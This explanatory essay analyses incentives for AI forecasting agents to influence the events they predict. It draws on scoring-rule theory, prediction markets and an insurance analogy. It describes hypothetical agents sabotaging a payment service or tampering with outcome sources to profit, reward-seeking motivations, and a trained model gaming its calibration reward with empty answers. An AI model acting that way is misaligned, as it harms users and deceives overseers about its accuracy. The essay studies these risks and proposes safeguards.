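# Should AI agents be rewarded for forecasting outcomes they can influence?

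## How forecasters are rewarded, and what insurable interest means

AI forecasting is the use of machine-learning systems, mostly language models with web search, to estimate how likely future events are. Developers usually reward these systems for accuracy. Either a training program scores each forecast once the outcome is known, or the system trades on its forecasts and its balance rises or falls. Both kinds of reward work as intended so long as the forecaster cannot change what happens. An AI agent is a model that can act through software tools as well as write text, so it can sometimes influence an outcome, and may find an event easier to cause than to predict. Insurers faced a version of this problem centuries ago, when people took out policies on ships and lives in which they had no stake. The law came to require an insurable interest, which means that only someone who is better off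 if the loss does not happen may hold the policy. A similar rule could in principle govern how developers score AI forecasters and how much trading agents may stake, though whether it would work is an open question.

Suppose an agent helps run an online payment service and also has a trading account. A prediction market, which is an exchange for bets on events, lists a contract that pays $1 if the service goes down before Friday and nothing otherwise. The agent buys 1,000 contracts at 20 cents each, for a total of $200. It gains $800 if the outage happens and loses the $200 if it doesn't. If the true probability of an outage is 20%, the bet breaks even on average (0.2 × $800 − 0.8 × $200 = 0). But the agent also has administrator access to the service, so it can profit without any skill at forecasting. Each percentage point it adds to the probability of an outage raises its expected profit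 by $10, and a configuration change that makes the outage certain raises it by the full $800.

The agent is hypothetical, but two law professors have already raised concerns about such contracts. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) classify contracts on website outages, flight delays and power blackouts as "sabotage-payoff" contracts, because employees, engineers and sometimes outsiders can cause the event.

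### Scores and prices

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Write p for the forecast probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

S(p, y) = −(p − y)²

so 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible. (Many papers drop the minus sign and treat lower as better.) Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, print the transcript of a model that had to say whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The model answered 0.20 and the question resolved as No, for a score of −(0.20 − 0)² = −0.04. Had the meeting taken place, the same answer would have scored −(0.20 − 1)² = −0.64.

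The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it believes. To see why, let q be that belief. A forecaster who reports p expects

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

and only the last term depends on the report. It vanishes when p = q. A forecaster who believes 20% expects −0.16 from saying so, −0.20 from reporting zero and −0.25 from reporting an even chance. Plenty of reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. If the score were minus the plain gap between p and y, the same forecaster would expect −0.32 from the honest report and −0.20 from reporting zero, so exaggeration would pay.

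Brier, who invented the score, wanted to stop forecasters from exaggerating and hedging. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he asked that a scoring scheme influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He was thinking of meteorologists who adjusted their numbers to suit the scoring system. Such adjustments are the only problem with rain forecasts, because meteorologists cannot make it rain. The algebra above can therefore safely treat q as fixed.

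Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that adding a term that depends only on the outcome doesn't change which report is best. If the forecaster gets an extra $5 whenever the service stays up, its best report is still q, but this outcome bonus does change which outcome it earns more from. A principal, the person or organisation that pays for, trains or deploys the forecaster, can therefore alter the forecaster's stake in the event without giving it a reason to misreport, at least while q stays fixed.

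Event contracts, like the one on the outage, reward accuracy with money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a guide to plans by the US derivatives regulator, a typical "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event occurs before a set date, and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. People commonly read a Yes price of 60 cents as a 60% chance, because someone who thinks the event has probability q values the contract at q dollars, and so buys below that price and sells above it. This reading is only approximate. Macey and Enriques cite an analysis of more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a large US exchange, in which low-priced contracts won substantially less often than their prices implied. A 20-cent outage contract may therefore mean a chance somewhat below 20%.

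The Brier score on a single question cannot change by more than 1, but a trader chooses how many contracts to buy, so its stake in the event grows with its money.

### How a forecaster can influence the result

The simplest way for an agent to influence an outcome is to publish its forecast, and even an honest agent that is only doing its job can have this effect. If the agent announces a 70% chance of an outage, worried customers may all log in at once to move their money and overload the service. Or the operator may read the forecast, add servers and prevent the outage. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast whose publication changes the probability of the event. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for the field.

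Acting on the event is different, and needs some means beyond the forecast itself. Here it is the administrator access.

That leaves the resolution, the official decision on whether the event happened. If the contract settles according to the service's public status page, an agent that can edit the page can win without any outage at all. Automated training has the same soft spot. In FutureWorld, a training system that Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built around real upcoming events, a program looks up each outcome on a source website and discards the question if it finds no valid answer. Over five days it found none for about 36% of questions. An agent able to delay a web page could therefore drop its worst forecasts from the record. (The agents in FutureWorld can only search the web, so this is a weakness of the design and not something they did.)

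Outcome manipulation includes both acting on the event and tampering with its resolution. It differs from manipulating the market price, which Macey and Enriques consider usually self-defeating because the manipulator buys at prices it knows to be wrong, and the contract still settles at $1 or nothing according to what happened. An agent that bets on the outage and then causes it doesn't have this problem, because the contract pays $1.

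### One house, several policies

Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 2% chance of burning down this year, and new wiring would cost the owner $2,000 and cut the risk to 1%. Without insurance, the wiring saves her $3,000 on average, so she pays for it. With a policy that covers the full value, the insurer bears the loss and the wiring saves her nothing, so she may well not install it. This is moral hazard, the change in behaviour that comes from being paid when a loss occurs, and it can happen without anyone committing a crime.

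How much her behaviour might change depends on the size of the payout. The premium doesn't affect this, because she pays it whether or not the house burns.

| Policy | Payout after a fire | Loss from the fire | Fire compared with no fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, no cover | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 worse |
| Owner, 80% cover | $240,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 worse |
| Owner, 100% cover | $300,000 | $300,000 | no difference |
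| Owner, 200% cover | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 better |
| Stranger, $300,000 policy | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 better |

A stranger who takes out fire insurance on someone else's house holds a wagering policy. He has no insurable interest, because a fire would cost him nothing, so any payout would leave him better off if the house burned. The law has long barred such policies (Britain voided wagers on other people's lives in 1774).

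The owner with 200% cover has an insurable interest, since it is her house and without a policy she would lose $300,000 in a fire. But the payout is twice her loss, so she now prefers a fire, which would leave her $300,000 ahead. The wiring is now a bad investment for two reasons, because it costs $2,000 and also lowers her expected profit by $3,000. Macey and Enriques give fire cover at 200% of a house's value as an example of a contract that the law does not allow because the moral hazard is excessive. The indemnity limit rules it out by capping the payout at the loss actually suffered. Insurable interest determines only who may hold a policy, so without the indemnity limit an owner with a real stake in her house can still have good reason to burn it down.

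At exactly 100% cover, she has no financial reason to prefer either outcome. She still has other reasons to avoid the loss, such as the danger to her family and the months in rented rooms. A forecasting agent may have no comparable reasons to avoid a bad outcome.

### Models in training and agents with money

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on 10,000 past questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was the Brier score. Afifi and colleagues let a model do its own web research on about 2,100 past questions, with filters meant to hide anything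 published after the forecast date. The reward was the Brier score plus 1, so a forecast like the one on Iran would earn 0.96.

In both projects the events were over before training began, so the model could not alter them. Han and colleagues work with events that are still open. At eight each evening their system collects questions about the next day, and the model searches the web and commits to a probability. At half past eight the following evening, a program looks up the outcomes and assigns the Brier rewards. With search as its only tool, the model has very little opportunity to interfere. A model with email or server access would have more. Training could reinforce interference even if the model had not planned it. If one attempt happened to help cause the event it forecast, the high score would reinforce whatever the model had done, including both good research and interference.

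Some developers use market prices as a training target because prices arrive more often than outcomes, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains. A model trained this way has an incentive to move prices even if it never trades for profit.

In the other setting, the agent has money to trade. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave each of six models a $10,000 account to trade on live exchanges. Every 15 to 45 minutes, an agent received prices and a statement of its holdings, could search the web and consult its notes, then chose whether to trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 broadly similar agents, funded by users, that traded cryptocurrency for three weeks.

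The Prediction Arena agents could not borrow or move funds elsewhere, and could put no more than 15% of an account into any one market. A cap like that limits the size of a bet but doesn't stop an agent from betting on a bad outcome. With 15% of a $10,000 account, an agent could buy 7,500 contracts at 20 cents each that pay $1 if a service fails, and gain $6,000 if it does. The short list of approved tools, which gave agents no access to a command line or files, was better protection against sabotage.

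### The proposed rule

The proposal is to put the agent in the position of a properly insured house owner. Someone first names the bad event, here the outage. Let W₁ be the agent's total if the bad event occurs and W₀ its total if it does not, counting all its contracts, scores, bonuses and losses. The agent may hold its position only if

W₀ > W₁

that is, the agent's total position must be better when the bad event does not occur. The difference W₁ − W₀ is the agent's net exposure, and the rule requires it to be negative.

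The agent at the payment service fails the test. Its W₁ is +$800 and its W₀ is −$200, a net exposure of +$1,000. Suppose the principal will deduct $1,500 from the agent's account if the service goes down. W₁ falls to −$700, W₀ stays at −$200, and the net exposure becomes −$500. The agent now passes with the same thousand contracts, which partly insure it against the deduction. It could hold up to 1,499 contracts and still pass. Their price doesn't affect this limit, for the same reason that the premium didn't matter for the house owner. At 1,500 contracts the agent would be fully insured, like the owner with 100% cover, which the indemnity limit permits but this rule does not.

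The same test applies to scores. A forecast of 0.20 on the outage earns −0.04 if the service stays up and −0.64 if it goes down, so the forecaster passes. A forecast of 0.80 earns −0.64 if the service stays up and −0.04 if it goes down, so the forecaster fails the test, even if 80% is their honest estimate. The principal would have to add an outcome bonus for that forecaster to pass.

Macey and Enriques draw on the same insurance doctrine, but they want exchanges and regulators to bar contracts that participants can readily influence, unless safeguards such as position limits remove the danger. The rule above would instead leave those contracts listed and apply to each holder's whole position, which is closer to what an insurer does.

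It also requires someone to create the agent's loss, which an insurer doesn't have to do for a homeowner. A homeowner automatically suffers a loss when the house burns, but an agent loses from an outage only what somebody has written into its reward or charged to its account. The $1,500 deduction works only if the agent's behaviour responds to its account balance.

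## Theory: why rewarding accuracy gives a forecaster reason to change events

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty treats the event's probability as a fixed number. Theorists have long known about this assumption. In a 1956 paper that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij quote in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. Without that assumption, a forecaster can raise its score either by learning more about the event or by making the event easier to predict.

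### Predictable events score better

Since the probability can now move, it needs its own letter. Let p be the probability of the event and r the number that the forecaster reports (the earlier formulas used p for the report). An honest forecaster sets r = p and expects a Brier score of

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

because p(1 − p) is a common factor and the remaining terms, 1 − p and p, add up to 1. The result is −0.25 for a coin toss, −0.16 at 20% or 80%, and 0 for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to. For any fixed p, honesty is the best policy, but some values of p pay much better than others.

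Suppose the agent that helps run a payment service now earns a Brier score for forecasting outages. If the risk of an outage is 20% and the agent forecasts 20%, its expected score is −0.16. It can raise that to 0 either by making an outage certain and forecasting 100%, or by ruling one out and forecasting 0%. Both options gain 0.16, so the score doesn't favour the harmless one. The choice then depends on which is easier. For outages that is usually sabotage, because one bad configuration change can take a service down, while nobody can guarantee that it stays up.

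An agent with less control improves its expected score to −0.09 by cutting the risk from 20% to 10%, but worsens it to −0.21 by raising the risk to 30%. Raising the risk would score better than doing nothing only if the agent could push it above 80%. A weak agent therefore gains by making the more likely outcome even more likely, which for a rare disaster means helping to prevent it.

Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of p. Such a function is always highest at an endpoint, here p = 0 or p = 1. An outcome bonus can make one endpoint higher than the other. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that AI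 systems rewarded for accuracy could push the world towards predictability, with bad effects on things like inflation, crime and healthcare.

A forecaster can also improve its expected score by giving bad advice that steers the principal towards an outcome that is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a principal chooses between two options and picks the one with the higher forecast chance of success. Suppose the options are projects with true chances of 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest about both, the principal picks the first and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If it instead claims that the first project has only a 20% chance, the principal picks the second, and the forecaster's expected score rises to about −0.19. The first project is never tried, so only the honest 25% forecast is scored, and the principal's chance of success is halved. Boeken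 and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, except one that gives the same score whatever happens, can elicit correct forecasts in every situation of this general kind.

### The stake that a forecast creates

Before the agent reports anything, a certain outage and a certain non-outage are equally attractive. Once it has submitted a forecast of r, it scores −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it does not. The difference is

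−(1 − r)² + r² = 2r − 1

After a forecast of 0.9, the agent scores −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't, so it scores 0.80 higher if the event happens. After a forecast of 0.2, it scores 0.60 lower if the event happens, and after a forecast of 0.5, it scores the same either way. If the score is the agent's only stake, its net exposure after a forecast of r, meaning how much more it gets if the event happens than if it doesn't, is 2r − 1.

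Even an honest agent has a reason to want an outage once it has put the risk at 90%, and each percentage point it then adds to the risk raises its expected score by 0.008. The score depends most on the outcome when the forecast is most confident, but those forecasts also leave the least room to raise the probability, because the event is already likely. For an honest forecaster who reports a probability r above 50%, making the event certain after forecasting raises the expected score by (1 − r)(2r − 1). This gain is largest at r = 0.75, where it is 0.125.

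This matters for any training program that leaves a gap between forecast and outcome. In FutureWorld the gap is about a day, so a model with better tools would have that long to try to make its submitted forecast come true.

### Forecasts that change the probability by themselves

Sometimes publishing the forecast is enough. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a report that pulls the probability towards itself:

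new probability = αr + (1 − α)p

Here p is the probability before the forecast, and α, the drift, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly people react to it. With α = 0, the forecast has no effect. With α = 0.2 and p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.8 raises the probability to 0.72. Inflation can work like this, because people who expect prices to rise buy early, which helps raise them.

Chan also adds an auditor, who is more likely to catch the forecaster the further the report is from p. A forecaster who is caught pays a fixed fine. Under any strictly proper rule, however large the fine, the honest report is the best one only if p is exactly 0.5 or the event was already certain.

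The loss of accuracy and the expected fine both grow with roughly the square of the gap between r and p, so an exaggeration of 0.01 lowers the expected reward by on the order of 0.0001. The benefit from moving the event grows in proportion to the gap itself. Under the Brier score, it starts at α(2p − 1) per unit of exaggeration, which is the drift multiplied by the stake that an honest forecast creates. A small enough exaggeration therefore raises the expected reward overall, except at p = 0.5, where the stake is zero.

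For the quadratic score, which on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, Chan finds the best report exactly:

r = p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

where k is the audit strength, the fine multiplied by a factor for how readily the auditor catches misreports (qc in the paper's notation). The formula holds while the denominator is positive, and a result above 1 or below 0 means reporting 1 or 0. With p = 0.7 and a drift of 0.2, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Without audits the denominator is 1.2, so the best report is 0.7 + 0.067, or about 0.767. With an audit strength of 2 the denominator rises to 3.2 and the best report falls to 0.725. The same formula gives the other rows below, all for p = 0.7.

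| Drift | Best report without audits | Probability after that report | Best report with audit strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.711 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.725 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.767 |

At a drift of 0.2, the event's probability hardly changes, and the main harm is that readers get a forecast more than five points too high. The forecaster's expected score improves only from −0.2100 to −0.2073, a gain so small that variation in individual outcomes could easily hide it during training. At a drift of 0.4, the forecaster's best report is 100%, but the event then has an 82% chance of happening.

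Chan also models the opposite reaction, in which extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win don't bother to vote. A forecaster who believes the chance is above 50% then does best to understate it. A principal who doesn't know how the audience reacts therefore won't know whether to adjust a forecast up or down.

Chan can restore honesty only by no longer rewarding accuracy. The forecaster gets a flat fee, and the audit alone gives it a reason to report p. For a human expert, this is a salary with a penalty for misconduct. But Chan doubts that this would work for algorithms, because it is unclear how anyone would penalize them. A developer could reduce the reward during training, but there may be no reward to reduce once the model is deployed and its weights no longer change. The audit also requires some knowledge of p, the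 number the principal wanted from the forecaster.

### Honest forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues let the probability depend on the report in almost any way, not just through a simple drift. They count a forecast as honest if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is announced, and they call such a forecast a fixed point. For example, 60% is a fixed point if announcing 60% leads to a probability of 60%. In Chan's drift model, p is the only fixed point as long as the drift is below 1.

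Their main example is a newspaper's AI that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula they choose for the readers' reaction has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each is an honest forecast, because publishing it makes the actual probability match it. The expected Brier scores are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09, so a forecaster choosing among honest answers would have no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. It would score better still, at −0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, although their formula then makes the actual probability 94.6%.

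The bank is not a freak case. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the relationship between report and probability is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, setting aside reports of complete certainty. They also show how wrong it can be. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, their bound amounts to

gap between report and resulting probability ≤ L × (distance of the report from 0.5)

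where L is the most that the probability can move for each point of change in the report. In the drift model L is simply α. With p = 0.7 and a drift of 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053, which is exactly the gap between the best report of 0.767 and the resulting 0.713. So the bound can't be tightened in general.

It also shows that the problem is minor when few people read the forecast or react to it, because L is then small and so is the gap. Forecasts near 50% are also fairly safe. The largest possible gap is 0.5L under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prices settle close to a fixed point in a prediction market where each trader has little weight.

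For yes-or-no questions, they can make the gap as small as they like if L has a known limit. But the scoring rule that does this has very uneven stakes, so the principal might have to offer an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. For questions with three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five outcomes, the average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

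Very strong influence narrows the gap again, so the gap does not measure harm. If the drift is 0.9 and p is 0.7, the best report is 100%, which makes the event 97% likely. The forecast is only three points off, but the forecaster has raised the event's probability by 27 points. A principal would therefore see an excellent accuracy record from a forecaster with a great deal of control over events.

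A fixed point is also not necessarily good for the people involved. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models a group facing a shared risk, whose members decide whether to trust forecasts of what the group will do. In that setting, searching for stable, accurate forecasts can lead, with high probability, to the lowest social welfare.

### Would a trained predictor seek influence?

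This mathematics describes a forecaster that picks whatever has the highest expected score. The obvious objection is that a model trained to predict doesn't do this, because it has learned to describe the world and has no goal of changing it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero make this a design principle in *The Scientist AI* (2026). They argue that a system can understand the world to any depth without having a preference about how it unfolds.

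*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that learns from a fixed set of past observations. No part of its training, including the updates and the choice of which version to keep, may reward or penalise a version of the model for what would follow from using its answers. The model may still predict the effects of its own forecasts, but it is not rewarded for bringing them about.

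They then prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, multiplied by a factor for how much training happens to favour the dangerous ones. They argue that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training encourages them. This is plausible for an elaborate plot, but they explicitly exclude harms that a single mistaken prediction could easily cause. One alarming forecast about a bank, for example, might start a run. The argument also covers only the predictor, not an agent built around it, such as the payment-service agent.

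Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of training carry this danger. They write that pressure to steer the world arises when developers choose between versions of a model by their forecast errors after deployment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier case for the same design, also accepts that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. The two sides therefore largely agree on the danger when models learn from events they could have affected, but disagree about how far a restricted form of training can rule it out.

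A model can influence events without having a goal. If developers keep whichever models score best, they will keep any that score well because they happen to make events easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test of this, in which a very simple program had to predict two random numbers. Each had an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became less variable in the next round and easier to predict. The program could therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

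The program almost never used the loophole when it was trained in the ordinary way, by small corrections after each error. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The programs were scored the same way as before, but with large populations they often used the loophole, even though none of them could plan. Krueger and colleagues say that the incentive was present all along and that ordinary training had hidden it until selection revealed it.

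They saw a similar pattern in a simulated news site, where programs had to predict what readers would click. Selection made the programs accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and by more. These are toy environments, designed so that influence was possible and easy to find, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. But they show that training can reward a system for changing the world even if the system didn't already want to.

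The forecaster's incentive to change events also depends on how training updates it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an ordinary gradient update takes the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. A forecast gets no extra credit for helping to cause the outcome, so this training should lead to honest fixed points. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, instead strengthen whatever raised the score, including any influence on the event.

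Turtel and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues avoided this by training on past events, but Hudson suggests that a model might still learn from historical data to aim for a high score, and then pursue that aim where it knows it can affect the outcome. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a general reason to take this possibility seriously. Reinforcement learning favours any motivation that produces high-scoring behaviour, so training could equally well produce a model that wants to describe the world accurately or one that wants a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning.

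The two models would give the same forecasts on past questions, but only the second would have a reason to cause an outage once it had server access. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the first essay, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. It also concedes that the theory leaves out how a model's motivations might change as it reflects on them. These are arguments about what could happen, with no estimate of how likely a forecasting model is to end up with either motivation.

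Selection also continues after training. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could favour influence. If users move their money to the trading agents with the best records, or companies keep switching to the supplier with the best live Brier score, they are selecting in roughly the same way as Krueger and colleagues did when they copied the top fifth. The restrictions that Bengio and colleagues propose would bind the developer, but they wouldn't stop customers from choosing forecasters by their records.

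## Theory: writing insurable interest into scores and stakes

An agent scored by the Brier rule gains as much from making an outage certain as from ruling one out. The principal can break this tie by paying an outcome bonus, b, whenever the outage does not happen. With r for the agent's report and y for the outcome (1 for an outage, 0 for none), the reward becomes

R(r, y) = −(r − y)² + b(1 − y)

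The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so for any fixed probability the honest report is still the best one. But the bonus lowers the agent's net exposure to an outage, which was 2r − 1 after a forecast of r, to

2r − 1 − b

The Brier score part, 2r − 1, is at most 1, so with a bonus of 1 the agent never gains from an outage. If the agent forecasts exactly 100%, that bonus leaves it indifferent, so a principal who wants an outage always to leave the agent worse off must set the bonus slightly above 1.

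The same bonus removes the incentive to plan an outage before forecasting. If the probability of an outage is p, an honest agent expects

−p(1 − p) + b(1 − p) = (1 − p)(b − p)

With b = 1 this is (1 − p)², which falls steadily as the risk rises. At a 20% risk the agent expects 0.64. It would get 0 by causing the outage and forecasting 100%, and 1 by removing the risk and forecasting 0%.

A smaller bonus stops some sabotage. An agent that could cause an outage at will before forecasting would expect 0 from causing it and (1 − p)(b − p) from leaving the system alone, so a bonus equal to p, or 0.2 at a 20% risk, is enough to deter it. But if the agent then sees warning signs and honestly forecasts 90%, a bonus of 0.2 leaves it with a net exposure of +0.6 and a reason to help the outage along. The principal doesn't know in advance what the agent will forecast, so it needs the full bonus unless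 it limits the forecasts.

### Logarithmic scores need a cap

Under the logarithmic score, the net exposure after a forecast of r is

ln r − ln(1 − r) − b = ln(r / (1 − r)) − b

The first term grows without limit as r approaches 100%, so no finite bonus is always enough. A principal using this score has to cap the forecasts. At a cap of 99%, the bonus must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6.

| Highest forecast allowed | Bonus needed, Brier score | Bonus needed, logarithmic score |
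|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| No cap | 1 | No finite bonus |

Only high forecasts need the cap, because low ones already leave the agent worse off if the event happens. But an agent that believes an outage is 99.9% likely then has to report 99%.

### Forecasting one's own work

A language model that answers a question and then states how likely its answer is to be right is forecasting an event it controls. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

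c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score. The extra c is an outcome bonus of 1 for avoiding the bad event, which here is a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right, and honest about it, expects p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. A model rewarded only for right answers got 63.0% right in testing, but its calibration error was 0.37. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar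 confidence. With the combined reward, the model got 62.1% right and the error was 0.03. On mathematics problems, the combined reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and hardly changed accuracy.

Damani and colleagues also tried leaving the bonus out. They took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded it with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earns a perfect Brier score when the answer is wrong. The model had made sure that the event it was forecasting, a correct answer, would not happen. An agent that causes an outage in order to predict it would also be controlling the event to improve its score, but by making it happen.

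They tested the logarithmic score on a toy task in which the model saw at most five draws from a five-way lottery, then guessed the next one or gave an invalid answer. Suppose its best guess has a 25% chance of being right. With a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, an honest guess earns an average of 0.06 under the Brier score and −0.31 under the logarithmic score, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under both. The model trained on the logarithmic score soon gave invalid answers almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained on the Brier score got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained on the logarithmic score reached 59.5% accuracy, so models don't always learn to exploit a loophole in the formula.

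Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, had worked out a similar rule for software teams. A manager forecasts when a task will be finished, and the worker controls how fast it goes. If both receive a plain squared-error score and the forecast is day eight, a worker who could finish on day five scores better by delaying until day eight. Bacon and colleagues show that the score must also penalise time taken, heavily enough to outweigh any gain in accuracy from going slowly. For tasks of at most ten days, a penalty of 20 points a day is enough. Finishing on day five then scores −9 − 100 = −109, and finishing on day eight scores −160.

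### Agents that already have an interest

A bonus of 1 is enough only if the agent has no stake in the event besides the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who also care about the decision that follows from their forecast. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall otherwise, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

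Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 40% or more, the rental is worth 0.1 Brier points to the forecaster, and the true chance of rain is 35%. Reporting 40% lowers the forecaster's expected score by only 0.05² = 0.0025 points, while the rental gains them 0.1. Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which gives the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever they gain from the decision. If the mayor deducts 0.1 whenever she rents the hall, honest reporting is again the forecaster's best policy. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty the best policy for such a forecaster has this form.

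The mayor needs to know the size of the kickback. If she knows each of the forecaster's gains only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if she always deducts the same point in the range, such as the lowest. The Brier score penalizes small misreports only slightly, so even with δ = 0.01, the forecaster could profit from shifting its report by up to ten percentage points. Boutilier points out that such shifts affect the mayor only when they change her decision, which happens only near her threshold, where the options are worth nearly the same to her.

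The same accounting applies to an agent that can act on the event. Suppose each Brier point is worth $100 and the agent at the payment service already holds 1,000 outage contracts. The contracts add $1,000 to its net exposure and the score can add up to $100, so the bonus has to be at least $1,100.

Boeken and colleagues apply the same logic to a forecaster that advises on a choice. The principal rewards it mainly for how well the chosen option turns out, and adds an accuracy score too small to outweigh the difference between any two options. For the projects with 50% and 25% chances of success, the forecaster could earn one point for a success plus a quarter of the Brier score. Honest forecasts then lead to the better project and an average reward of 0.44. Lying to steer the principal to the worse project, which earned more than honesty under the plain Brier score, now earns an average of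 only 0.20. To use this method, the principal must know roughly how far apart the options are, which is part of what it wanted the forecaster to find out.

### The cost of paying many forecasters

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, start from the worry that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage an attack. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to act against the principal's interests, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property. For one yes-or-no event, the definition implies that such a rule must pay the forecaster at least as much when the bad event does not happen as when it does, whatever the report. The bonus of 1 meets this condition.

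They also show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must pay, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the problem. A market scoring rule, a common way to combine forecasts, helps explain why. Each forecaster in turn revises the current forecast and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. These payments add up to the last forecast's score minus the first's, so under the Brier score a principal who starts the forecast at 50% pays at most 0.25 points, however many people take part.

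But someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 90% has a net exposure of 2 × 0.7 = +1.4. Others may have lowered the forecast and have the opposite exposure, but that doesn't restrain the person who raised it. Everyone who could cause the event therefore needs their own bonus. If the bonus depended on a person's own report, they would have a reason to misreport, so it has to cover the largest rise they could have made, which is worth up to 2 points. For 200 forecasters, the bonuses could total 400 points.

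Shrinking all the scores would reduce the total payout, but it would also weaken the incentive to forecast carefully. In an erratum to their paper, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) define a measure of that incentive. A rule provides incentive c if, for any fixed dummy report, there is some situation in which an honest report earns at least c more than the dummy report. The Brier score provides an incentive of 0.25, because someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25 points worse than an honest forecaster when the outcome is certain.

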